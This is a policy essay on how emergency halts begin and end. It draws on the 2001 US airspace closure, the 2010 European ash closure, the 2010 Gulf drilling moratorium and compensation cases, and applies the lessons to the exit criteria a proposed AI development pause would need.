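Following the plan exactly would have been dangerous. General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded North American air defence, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the military could not have kept thousands of airliners safely apart. The plan also involved switching off navigation aids so that enemy bombers couldn't use them, but airliners needed them to land. Eberhart agreed only to a modified version, which left the aids on, kept the FAA in charge of traffic and exempted police and medical flights. The military put this into effect around 11 a.m., when most aircraft had already landed.

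The FAA was much slower when managers had to pass a decision upwards. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland, who were tracking the hijacked United 93, asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets. The Command Center told them that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the Command Center raised the question with headquarters, and someone there replied, "Oh, God, I don't know." Headquarters had still not asked the military for help when United 93 crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought back.

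The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call, but before 10 a.m. none of the three included the right people from both the FAA and the military. This mattered little for the landing order, because the Command Center could reach every control centre directly. The FAA landed 4,500 aircraft that morning, probably because it needed nobody else's agreement to do so, but it never managed to ask for fighters to intercept United 93.

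### Canada and the staged reopening

Flights from Europe were already approaching, and some no longer had enough fuel to turn back. The United States refused to let them in because any of them might have had hijackers on board. Its halt worked partly because Canada accepted that risk and took them. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001* puts the number of flights Canada took at about 235, and USA Today puts it at 252. Canada closed its own airspace within an hour of the American order, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

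The FAA began planning the restart only after the last aircraft had landed. On 12 September Mineta allowed flights interrupted by the attacks to continue, only after airports and airlines had put strict security measures in place, according to PBS's *Limited Flights Resume* (2001). Wider service resumed from the next day, "a little at a time", as the director of air traffic told staff. FlightGlobal reported that airports could reopen as they complied with the new rules, and that foreign airlines also had to show that they complied. Boston's Logan airport, where two of the hijacked flights had started, stayed closed longer.

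Private flying resumed last. The government let crop dusters and some other private aircraft fly again on 14 September 2001, according to an FAA chronology quoted by 911plus. Flight schools, sightseeing trips and news helicopters circling over a story were still banned after restrictions were eased further on 19 September. Although the hijackers had used airliners, small aircraft may have been grounded longer because they use thousands of airfields with no security staff to enforce new rules. Airlines fly from airports that have such staff.

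### A rule against any ash

In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia. The ash melted inside the engines and all four stopped, but the crew restarted three and landed. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, later told pilots to avoid ash at any concentration. Following this guidance cost airlines little for decades, because they could usually fly round an ash cloud. Haines (2010), chief executive of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), explained in *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* that the guidance was based on the assumption that there would always be room to do so.

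Eyjafjallajökull erupted explosively beneath 200–300 metres of ice on 14 April 2010. *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) reports that meltwater shattered the magma into unusually fine particles, which the jet stream carried across Europe. Settled weather then kept the ash over some of the world's busiest air routes. From noon on 15 April, NATS, which runs British air traffic control, refused to clear flights through the affected airspace. Other countries did the same when the ash reached them.

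Regulators had no alternative to the rule. EASA pointed out that month that there was no certification standard for flying through ash, and engine manufacturers advised keeping their engines out of ash entirely, according to the CAA (2010). In a briefing that May, which Stephen (2016) released under a freedom of information request, the CAA acknowledged that the zero limit was "not based on hard scientific evidence". The British government had considered the danger but dropped it from its assessment of major risks in 2009, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

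Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights. At the peak, on 18 and 19 April, the closures grounded 29% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity. IATA, the airlines' trade body, estimated in *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull’s Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010) that airlines lost $1.7 billion in revenue. This figure excludes both the cost of looking after stranded passengers and the savings on fuel, which could have reached $110 million a day.

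### Forecasts and test flights

To apply the rule, regulators had to know where the ash was. They relied mainly on forecasts of its spread from a computer model at the Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre in London, one of nine such centres worldwide. Because the guidance banned flying through any ash at all, the centres had needed to forecast only whether ash would be present, not how much.

The charts therefore covered a lot of air that contained little ash. Speaking for U.S. airlines, Hendricks (2010) complained in *ATA remarks by Vice President, Operations and Safety Tom Hendricks* that the first advisories included concentrations 10,000 times lower than the level thought to cause catastrophic engine failure.

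Scientists checked the forecasts using six ground-based lasers and a research aircraft over Britain. They found ash, and an operator landing at Penzance found some on its aircraft. The model correctly showed that ash had reached Britain, but there were too few measurements to show how much was in the air across the continent.

Airlines and manufacturers began collecting their own evidence. On 18 April British Airways flew a jet without passengers behind the research aircraft. The next day Airbus flew an A380 for nearly four hours and an A340 for five, and found nothing wrong with either. Giovanni Bisignani, who led the airlines' trade body, IATA, urged governments to manage the risk instead of closing all airspace (IATA, 2010). The proposals included flying only by day or in particular corridors, and inspecting engines more often. The international pilots' federation replied that safety,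 not economics, should determine when flights resumed (eTurboNews).

A few undamaged jets were weak evidence that flying was safe. If the ash would have damaged one flight in a hundred, twenty test flights would still have had about a four in five chance of all returning unharmed, but about 190 of the 19,000 flights cancelled each day at the peak would have been damaged had they flown. The tests also came late. Gislason and colleagues report that the volcano's ash output fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level after 18 April, so the Airbus crews probably met less ash than airliners would have on the first days.

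### Two milligrams per cubic metre

The CAA held conference calls with almost 100 organisations to work out how much ash an engine could tolerate. On 18 April the engine manufacturers asked for more data on the ash levels their engines would face, and a day later some still had not agreed to any change. They had good reason to be cautious, because they would share the blame for a crash, while airlines bore most of the cost of waiting. Meanwhile, European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three zones before the manufacturers had approved flying in any ash.

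On the afternoon of 20 April, the manufacturers accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. The CAA's board met 45 minutes later, and British airspace reopened at 10 p.m. Nobody could fly where the concentration was above 2 milligrams. Airlines could fly between 0.2 and 2 milligrams if they did extra inspections, and could operate normally below 0.2. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, added a buffer of 60 nautical miles around the no-fly zone. The CAA dropped the buffer on 10 May after reviewing more data.

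According to Hendricks, the new limit was still only a thousandth of the concentration thought to cause engine failure, which implies that engines would fail at around 2 grams per cubic metre.

In 2001 the American government also had to write its reopening conditions while flights were halted, but it could set its own security rules and order airlines to follow them. Regulators in 2010 needed a judgement about engines that only the manufacturers could make, and nobody had obtained it in advance. If the manufacturers had agreed to the same limit a year earlier, the closure would probably have been shorter and covered less of Europe. Some airspace would still have closed, since ash levels above 2 milligrams shut airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland again in early May.

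The new limit made the forecasts more important, because the model now had to predict how much ash there was. On 12 May an association of 36 European airlines said its members had lost confidence in the London centre, since flights had shown no sign of ash on aircraft or engines (AEA, 2010). The claim about ash was exaggerated. Two days later the CAA reported that inspectors had found ash deposits on some aircraft, though no damage.

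### Was the ash dangerous?

Gislason and colleagues collected ash from the ground about 55 km east of the crater on 15 April, before rain or fog could alter it. They compared it with a second sample from 27 April, after meltwater had stopped flowing into the crater.

The first sample was much finer. Even its smallest particles had sharp edges, and the ash stayed sharp after two weeks of stirring in water. It was harder than an aircraft's windows and aluminium, so it could have sandblasted them. The volcanic glass in it melted completely by 1,147°C, well below the 1,500–2,000°C that a jet engine reaches. Gislason and colleagues concluded that the concerns about air travel were "well grounded".

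The samples can't settle whether closing the airspace was right, though news coverage presented them as proof that it was. They show what the ash would do to an aircraft that met enough of it, but not how much ash was over London or Frankfurt. The same paper plays down the danger to people's lungs in Europe because the ash had thinned out so much on the way, which would have reduced the danger to engines too. The closure was defensible on 15 April, when nobody knew the ash concentration or how much an engine could tolerate, but by 19 April the case for keeping all the affected airspace closed was much weaker.

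The paper's practical contribution was a set of quick laboratory tests for the size, shape, hardness and melting point of fresh ash. Forecasters could combine the results with estimates of the amount of ash and the plume's height to predict the risk to aircraft.

### Later eruptions

Another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011. New rules now let airlines fly through denser ash if they had prepared a safety case, with advice from the manufacturers, setting out the risks and how they would control them. The CAA reports that airlines cancelled only 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe between 23 and 25 May. It credits the new rules, but the disruption also lasted only a few days and affected much less of British airspace than in 2010, so comparing the two eruptions overstates the rules' effect.

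A British airline now needs the CAA to accept its safety case before it can fly in air with between 2 and 4 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, which was off limits when the airspace reopened in April 2010. After a 2018 decision, the ash centres are also moving from charts that show only whether ash is present to forecasts of how much there is, according to Rolls-Royce's *Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (2024). Since 2015 EASA's certification rules have required manufacturers to establish how volcanic ash affects an engine, so for new designs regulators should no longer have to get that information from them during an eruption.

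## The 2010 offshore drilling moratorium and how emergency halts end

On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a well for BP. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. The US government halted most new deepwater drilling at the end of May and lifted the halt in October, but approved no deepwater drilling permit until the following February. People argued over whether the whole industry had to stop and what it would take to start again, though few disputed that drilling needed to become safer.

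### Thirty-three rigs

The accident was a blowout, in which pressurized oil and gas escape from a well and the crew can't stop them. The blowout preventer on BP's well, a stack of valves and shears meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, failed. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that someone had connected a hydraulic hose incorrectly, so the operator repeatedly tried to activate one part of the preventer but activated another instead.

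Ten days after the explosion, President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what would make offshore drilling safe. Salazar stopped issuing new drilling permits in the meantime. On 28 May, the day after releasing the report, he suspended new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. The department's drilling regulator defined deep water as anything over 500 feet. Work stopped on 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, which reproduces an account by the presidential commission on the spill.

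The moratorium stopped deepwater drilling but let companies keep pumping oil from the 591 deepwater wells already in production and keep drilling in shallow water, according to a federal inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). Some crews kept drilling into June because they had to reach a point where they could safely plug a well before leaving it.

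### The Hornbeck ruling

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined the suit. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency hasn't explained how its evidence led to the decision. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on this ground in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010).

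Feldman found that Salazar's report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet but never mentioned the 500-foot line. The report did not analyze the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower halt, such as suspending each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

The report's summary also said that seven engineering experts had reviewed its recommendations. Five of them objected that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. The draft they saw had proposed stopping only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

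Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, used the same comparison to defend the halt. He argued in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why.

The comparison depends on whether the rigs shared a fault. Rigs differ from each other much more than 747s do, but they relied on the same kind of last-resort equipment, and the government had test results for it. In one study, the shears on three of six rigs failed to cut their pipe samples. In another, shears failed to cut 7.5% of 214 samples at the pressure tested. Feldman couldn't see how these results supported a line at 500 feet, and he was right that they didn't. They are reasonable evidence that the problem went beyond one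 rig, but Salazar had not made that argument in his one-page order.

### The second order

For 20 days after the ruling, the halt had no legal force, but there was no sign of any rig going back to work. Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that a new order was coming, and a senior official repeated this to the industry at a meeting six days later. One company's lawyer took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Fifth Circuit, 2013).

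Salazar issued the second order on 12 July. The appeals court later described it as the same "in scope and substance" as the first, with fuller reasons and more evidence. The new order defined the affected rigs by their type of blowout preventer instead of by depth. According to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the pause would give companies time to show they could respond to another spill while BP's was using most of the available equipment. It would also give officials time to work out how to contain a blowout and study what had caused this one. The order would last until 30 November, or until Salazar decided drilling was safe.

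The law professor Holly Doremus expected this version to survive in court because it met Feldman's main objection, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Interior hits the pause button again*. No court decided whether it was lawful, because Salazar lifted it first. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in costs, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because the injunction had not forbidden a new order.

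### Lifted in October, idle until February

The Interior Department announced two sets of rules on 30 September. One covered well design, cementing and blowout preventers, and required an outside expert to verify that a preventer's shears could cut the pipe. The other made every offshore operator follow a 13-point safety management system, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Interior Secretary Announces New Drilling Rules* (2010).

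Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. According to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar: Deepwater Drilling May Resume* (2010), an operator could resume drilling only if its chief executive certified that it complied with all the rules and it proved that it could quickly get equipment to contain a deepwater blowout. The regulator also planned to inspect every deepwater operation before drilling restarted.

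Operators took longest to show that they could contain a blowout. In late January 2011 none had yet done so, a spokeswoman for the regulator said, according to Claims Journal (2011). Companies solved this by paying for shared equipment. On 28 February the regulator approved the first permit, for Noble Energy, which had contracted to use another group's capping stack, a device that closes off a leaking well (BOEMRE, 2011). The permit let Noble finish a well it had abandoned in June. The halt had been lifted 137 days after the first order, and the first permit took another 139 days. The regulator's director had promised the first permits by the end of 2010, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*.

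Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium". The rig owner Ensco sued over the delays, and on 17 February 2011 Judge Feldman gave the government 30 days to decide on five permit applications. "Not acting at all is not a lawful option," he wrote (Courthouse News). The applications had been waiting for four to nine months, while permits had taken about two weeks before the spill (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge to Salazar*, 2011). In May he set the same deadline for six more applications (Fox News, *Judge orders action on 6 Gulf drilling permits*).

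It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit or the containment equipment ended the wait, because both reached a critical point in February. According to the regulator, an applicant first proved in mid-February that it could contain a blowout. The regulator, since renamed BSEE, says it had approved 165 permits for 46 deepwater wells by the time BP itself got a permit in late 2011.

GAO measured the delay for exploration plans, which companies need before they apply for a drilling permit. The median review of a deepwater plan took 38 days before the spill, 57 in the months after the halt and 47 by the summer of 2011. These figures understate the slowdown because they leave out plans still awaiting a decision when each period ended. GAO counted about 11 approved plans a month before the spill and two a month just after the halt.

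### The jobs that mostly did not disappear

Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana called the moratorium a second economic disaster for the Gulf Coast, and early forecasts supported her claim. The Interior Department's preliminary analysis estimated a temporary loss of 23,000 jobs. In mid-September an inter-agency report lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000. Days later Joseph Mason of Louisiana State University criticised the government's methods and predicted a loss of 19,536 jobs, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010).

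The federal economists started from a figure close to Mason's. They calculated that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months. Using a standard multiplier to include the effects on suppliers, shops and other businesses gave nearly 20,000 lost jobs. But they assumed that only 40–60% of the usual effect would occur, mainly because companies had kept most of their workers. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objected that the lower estimate came mostly from this assumption.

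Other evidence suggests the assumption was roughly right. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July. By mid-September, only 820 of the more than 300,000 people claiming unemployment benefit in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were doing so because of the moratorium, though self-employed people couldn't claim.

BP had also set up a $100 million fund for idled rig workers, with grants of $3,000 to $30,000. Up to 9,000 people were expected to apply, but nine days before the deadline only 356 had, according to Claims Journal (2010). Even if all 356 had received the maximum, the fund would have spent less than $11 million. The charity running it planned a second round for workers on supply boats and in other support jobs.

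The economist Joseph Aldy, who had worked in the White House during the spill, published a fuller study in 2014. He compared the Gulf's coastal counties with places further away and found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly those that depended on oil. But this was the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium. BP was hiring boats and workers all along the coast, which could have hidden losses from the halt. His result refutes the predictions of a regional collapse, but it doesn't show that the moratorium did no harm. The inter-agency report predicted that small suppliers would suffer most, and a few failed businesses would hardly show in a parish's employment figures.

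### Six ways a halt can end

| Ending | Example | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A timer runs out | American share trading restarts after 15 minutes | The danger may still be there |
| Someone fixes and tests a defect | Boeing changed the 737 MAX's software | Engineers must know what is wrong, or how to contain it |
| Officials clear operators one by one | The Treasury licensed sound banks in 1933 | Reviews can be slow, or too hasty to mean much |
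| A new standard replaces the halt | An ash limit reopened British airspace in 2010 | Experts may not agree on the standard |
| The parties negotiate | A Japanese governor's consent let Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart | The bargain may have little to do with safety |
| The halt becomes permanent | Germany closed its nuclear industry | Owners cannot earn a restart by proving their plants safe |

The drilling moratorium combined several ways of ending a halt. It had an end date, but Salazar replaced it early with new standards, and officials then cleared operators one by one, so politicians could truthfully say the moratorium was over while most rigs were still idle.

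If nobody acts, a halt with an expiry date ends, but a halt that requires officials to clear each operator continues. After October 2010 the regulator could keep a rig idle by leaving its application unanswered, so the companies went back to court.

### Sunset clauses and temporary measures that last

A sunset clause makes a law or order expire on a set date unless lawmakers or officials renew it. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws are well suited to new risks, because lawmakers can act on poor information and must reconsider the law when they know more. The same argument supports putting a time limit on an emergency halt.

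In practice renewal can become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress granted 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. American presidents have had to renew national emergencies every year since the 1970s, and they have renewed one about Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. If a measure has no expiry date, officials may forget to end it. A Senate committee found in 1973 that the banking emergency Roosevelt had declared in 1933 was still in force.

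From the early 1980s, Congress banned new oil leases in large areas of federal waters through one-year clauses in its spending laws. It renewed them every year until 2008, when it let them lapse after fuel prices reached a record, even though the risk of a spill hadn't fallen. A sunset clause forces a decision, but politicians may base it on whatever voters are angry about when the clause expires.

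### Exit criteria and the AI pause

Exact exit criteria protect the companies a halt stops, because a company that knows what it must prove can spend money proving it, and officials who dislike the industry can't keep inventing new objections. The second drilling order offered little of this protection. Officials explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill new moratorium explained* (2010) that Salazar would decide later which of the slower rules had to be in place before drilling resumed.

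But criteria written in May 2010 could easily have been wrong. Investigators didn't yet know why the well had blown out, and nobody knew that it would leak until the middle of July. A list written then would probably have focused more on preventing blowouts than on containing them, though containment became the main condition for a permit. Precise criteria can still be poor ones, as with the old rule against flying through any volcanic ash, which closed a lot of airspace that was probably safe.

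Policymakers can set the procedure for ending a halt in advance and leave the thresholds open. Salazar's second order came close. It listed the problems to solve and required the regulator to report on them by 31 October, although its test for restarting, "an acceptable margin of safety", was vague.

The same argument arose over AI in June 2026, after Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems could soon design their own successors. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, treated the report as a call for a worldwide pause and objected that it had no exit criteria. The report acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what lifts it and who decides, but specified none of these. Hahn asked how well researchers would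 need to understand the inner workings of AI models before development could resume, and who would check. Hahn argued that without answers, a pause only defers the problem. Anthropic's chief executive has since rejected a pause, but the objection applies to any proposed pause.

Supporters of a pause can reply that experts could write the evidence standards while it lasts. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take roughly this approach in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want a global halt to last until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without risking catastrophe. They don't define that level of confidence, and think reaching it could take decades. Their research agenda includes planning for a long moratorium during a shorter initial pause.

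The drilling moratorium gives this reply some support, because officials wrote the rules and companies arranged the containment equipment after the halt had begun. But they had two advantages that AI researchers lack. Engineers had just capped BP's well, which showed that a containment system could work, and the Interior Department had clear authority to judge drilling applications. AI developers have not agreed on what would demonstrate that a very capable model is safe, and no international body has the power to accept such a demonstration.

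A pause could still begin before anyone knew the right thresholds if policymakers named a judge, set a date for publishing draft standards and decided what would happen if the standards were late. If the pause continued by default when the standards were late, developers would have a strong reason to help write workable ones, and people who wanted AI stopped for good would have a reason to stall. If it lapsed by default, those incentives would reverse.

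## Paying halted firms, from the 2001 airline rescue to Germany's nuclear settlement

When a government halts firms in an emergency, most of them bear the loss themselves. The United States did not compensate the drilling companies it halted in 2010, and BP funded the grants for idle rig workers. But Congress paid airlines after the 2001 attacks, and Germany eventually paid the owners of the reactors it closed after Fukushima. In both cases the firms had obeyed before anyone agreed to pay them. These payments can therefore show whether compensation makes a halt easier to defend afterwards, but not whether it makes firms more willing to stop. Farming offers better evidence on firms' willingness, because governments promise in advance to pay for animals they destroy.

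### The airline rescue

President Bush signed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) on 22 September, eleven days after the September 11 attacks. It offered airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, under which the government would repay lenders if the airlines couldn't. Blair reports in *The Economics of Post-September 11 Financial Aid to Airlines* that the ten largest airlines had received more than $2 billion by 5 October.

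The grants covered losses from the order that grounded flights and any further losses that the attacks caused before the end of the year. These losses were hard to calculate because the industry was already in trouble. Lewinsohn (2005) reports in *Bailing Out Congress* that even before the attacks, analysts had expected it to lose between $2 billion and $3 billion in 2001.

The Department of Transportation compared each airline's forecast from before 11 September with its actual results up to 31 December, as GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2004) explains. Suppose an airline had expected revenue of $500 million and costs of $480 million, but actually had revenue of $300 million and costs of $400 million. Its result fell from a $20 million profit to a $100 million loss, so its claim was $120 million. The $80 million it saved by cutting costs reduced the claim. Payments were also capped according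 to each airline's share of the industry's capacity in August 2001. If this airline flew 2% of the passenger industry's seat-miles, it could receive at most 2% of the $4.5 billion set aside for passenger airlines, or $90 million.

The department generally refused to pay for the fall in the value of aircraft. It argued that nobody could separate the effects of the attacks from those of the economic slowdown, and that it was already paying for the lost revenue that made the aircraft worth less. Airlines with optimistic forecasts could claim more than those with pessimistic ones. No airline could have inflated its forecast to claim more, because nobody expected a rescue, but a standing scheme with the same formula would give firms a reason to do so.

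The 14 largest airlines claimed $5.6 billion and recovered about 73% of it, according to GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003). The cap set the payment for 355 of the 448 applicants that were paid. Calculating actual losses was slow, and airlines paid on that basis waited over three and a half months longer on average than those paid at the cap.

Senator Peter Fitzgerald of Illinois, who had voted against the act, thought it far too generous. Fitzgerald (2001), in *The Airline Bailout Package*, calculated that the airlines had lost at most $1.36 billion in revenue while the government kept them on the ground, or $340 million a day for four days, about a quarter of what the largest airlines claimed. Most of the rest was lost because passengers were afraid to fly or had less reason to travel. Hotels and car rental firms had lost the same customers and were soon asking Congress for money too. Fitzgerald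 also objected that the act rescued shareholders but did nothing for the baggage handlers and flight attendants who had lost their jobs.

The loan guarantees had much stricter conditions than the grants. An airline had to show that it couldn't reasonably borrow elsewhere, and had to freeze the pay of most staff earning over $300,000. The board that ran the programme could also demand a share of any later gains, and took options on up to a third of America West. The board issued $1.56 billion in guarantees and rejected almost $2 billion in requests. Lewinsohn considers the act a success because it prevented a wave of bankruptcies immediately after the attacks without permanently protecting weak airlines. Blair is more doubtful. She accepts that a country benefits from having a complete air network, but doesn't think this shows that the government should subsidise particular airlines.

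These arguments are about rescuing an industry. We can learn little from the act about paying for a halt, because no airline had resisted the grounding and most of the money was not compensation for it.

### When the law requires payment

Courts usually distinguish between taking property and stopping its owner from doing harm with it. A government that takes a farm to build a road must pay for it. But in 1928 the US Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease that harms apple trees, without paying for the timber. The court has also been reluctant to treat a temporary halt as a taking. In 2002 it ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

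German law makes a similar distinction, but courts can still order compensation when a restriction is disproportionate. The utilities E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall tested the limits of this rule when they challenged the 2011 nuclear phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the closures were not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the companies' property, according to its summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*. The court also accepted that parliament could consider a change in how the public viewed the risk when regulating such a hazardous technology, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors. Parliament still had to treat the owners proportionately, so the court examined their losses one by one.

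| Loss | Did the state owe something? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 extra years of operation that parliament had granted in 2010 | No | This was a political decision, not something the companies had earned, and it was only months old |
| Money spent on reactors because of that extension | Yes | Parliament had encouraged the spending and then reversed itself |
| Electricity allowances from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use | Yes | The allowances were themselves compensation for the original phase-out |

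Germany's 2002 phase-out law gave each reactor an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, but set no closing dates. Owners could transfer allowances to newer reactors. Once parliament added closing dates, RWE and Vattenfall did not have enough reactor time left to use their allowances, while their competitors E.ON and EnBW did.

On this reasoning, a government can halt a hazardous industry without compensating firms for all the profit they might have made. It becomes liable mainly when firms have relied on a specific promise it made. At least under law like Germany's, a government that wants to be able to halt AI development cheaply should therefore be careful about what it promises developers.

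### Ten years to settle the bill

The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed a compensation law that would take effect only when the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that approval was unnecessary. The Commission's competition department sent an informal letter, and the German environment ministry announced that this was enough. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), finding that the law had never come into force. It also found that the law would have been inadequate anyway, because companies had to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors before claiming compensation, without knowing what terms they had to accept.

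Meanwhile Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, was pursuing a separate claim before an international tribunal. The Energy Charter Treaty lets foreign investors in energy projects bring such cases, but not domestic firms like the German utilities. Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*. Germany spent about €21.7 million on lawyers, experts and fees in the case, as Clean Energy Wire reported in *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out*.

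In March 2021 the government and the four utilities agreed on a total of €2.428 billion. The bill to carry this out, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), gave Vattenfall €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. Only €142.5 million of the total was for wasted investments, and the rest for unused allowances. In return the companies dropped all their lawsuits over the phase-out and promised not to bring new ones. The tribunal closed Vattenfall's case that November without deciding whether Germany had broken the treaty.

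In *Die Schlussrechnung*, the energy researcher Hans-Jochen Luhmann (2021) called the settlement lopsided because the state paid RWE and Vattenfall for being able to produce less than the 2002 law had allowed, but collected nothing from EnBW and E.ON, which could produce more. He also suspected that the tribunal case had given Vattenfall extra bargaining power. The prices in the bill don't support that suspicion. RWE, which had no access to the tribunal, received €33.22 for each megawatt-hour it could not produce. Vattenfall received the same rate for its Brunsbüttel reactor and an average of €28.81 for Krümmel. The tribunal case may still have made the government keener to settle.

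The three-month moratorium of 2011 led to separate claims. In 2014, E.ON sued for €382 million and EnBW for €261 million in damages for the electricity they lost during it. German courts rejected both claims in 2016 because the companies had not challenged the shutdown orders at the time (World Nuclear News, *Court rejects EOn's compensation claim*). EnBW had announced in April 2011 that it doubted the moratorium was legal but would not go to court (World Nuclear News, *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*). RWE, which had sued immediately, won a ruling that the order was unlawful. This perverse result will probably make utilities less willing to cooperate the next time a government asks them to in an emergency. Firms would find it easier to obey a halt if they could comply first and claim later without losing their rights.

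Germany went ahead with the closures during the litigation, so it paid to end the lawsuits, not to make the closures possible. Deciding in 2011 which losses to compensate would probably have avoided years of argument, though the companies might still have fought over the amounts.

### When airlines and manufacturers pay

European airlines received almost no public money for the ash closure of 2010, and the law added to their costs. An EU regulation of 2004 requires an airline to feed and house passengers whose flights it cancels, even when the cancellation is not its fault. Ryanair refused to reimburse Denise McDonagh, who had waited a week in Portugal for a flight to Dublin and wanted about €1,130 for meals, a hotel and transport. In January 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled that the duty had no limit in time or money, even when a volcano had closed the airspace. The duty made each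 extra day of closure more expensive for airlines, which gave them another reason to press for reopening.

Boeing paid for much of the 737 MAX grounding because its design was at fault. In 2019 it recorded an $8.3 billion charge for concessions to customers, which could include cash, discounts and other benefits. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, gave its employees about $125 million from its first settlement with Boeing.

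Making the party at fault pay seems fair, and it gives manufacturers a strong reason to build safe products. But it also makes admitting a fault expensive. A company that expects to owe its customers billions after a grounding has a strong motive to believe its product is safe enough to keep flying.

### Paying farmers for destroyed flocks

Governments pay farmers for a different reason, to get them to report disease. When a test finds highly pathogenic avian influenza on an American poultry farm, the Department of Agriculture has the whole flock killed and pays the owner the birds' market value. It doesn't pay for birds that have already died of the virus, or for income the farmer loses while the barns are empty. The virus can kill most of a flock of chickens within days, so a farmer who waits to report can lose both the birds and the payment.

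Such a fast, visible disease is hard to hide for long, which makes it a weak test of whether the money changes behaviour. Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, develops over years, and a farmer can quietly sell a suspect animal. In a 2000 paper on four decades of American scrapie payments, the economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm found that farmers turned in more infected sheep when the payment was high compared with the market price. This is fairly good evidence that payment encourages reporting, though part of the increase could have come from farmers doing less to keep the disease out.

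Economists call that second possibility moral hazard: people take more risks when somebody else will cover the loss. The Department of Agriculture has worried about it too. After about 50 million birds were lost in an outbreak in 2014–15, it made larger farms adopt a biosecurity plan, a set of precautions to keep disease out, before they could receive payment. It initially let farms certify their own plans. In December 2024, after paying dozens of farms that had been infected more than once, it began requiring infected farms to pass an audit before restocking if they wanted to stay eligible. The payments clearly had not persuaded every farmer to take enough care, though repeated infections don't prove carelessness, because some farms are close to lakes full of wild ducks.

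The 2016 rules also divided the payment between the company that owned the birds and the contract farmer who raised them. This is sensible because the farmer usually notices the first sick birds, and would have less reason to report them without a share of the money. An indemnity for a halted AI company would similarly discourage reporting if the money went to shareholders while the engineers who reported the fault lost their jobs.

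### A firm that finds a fault

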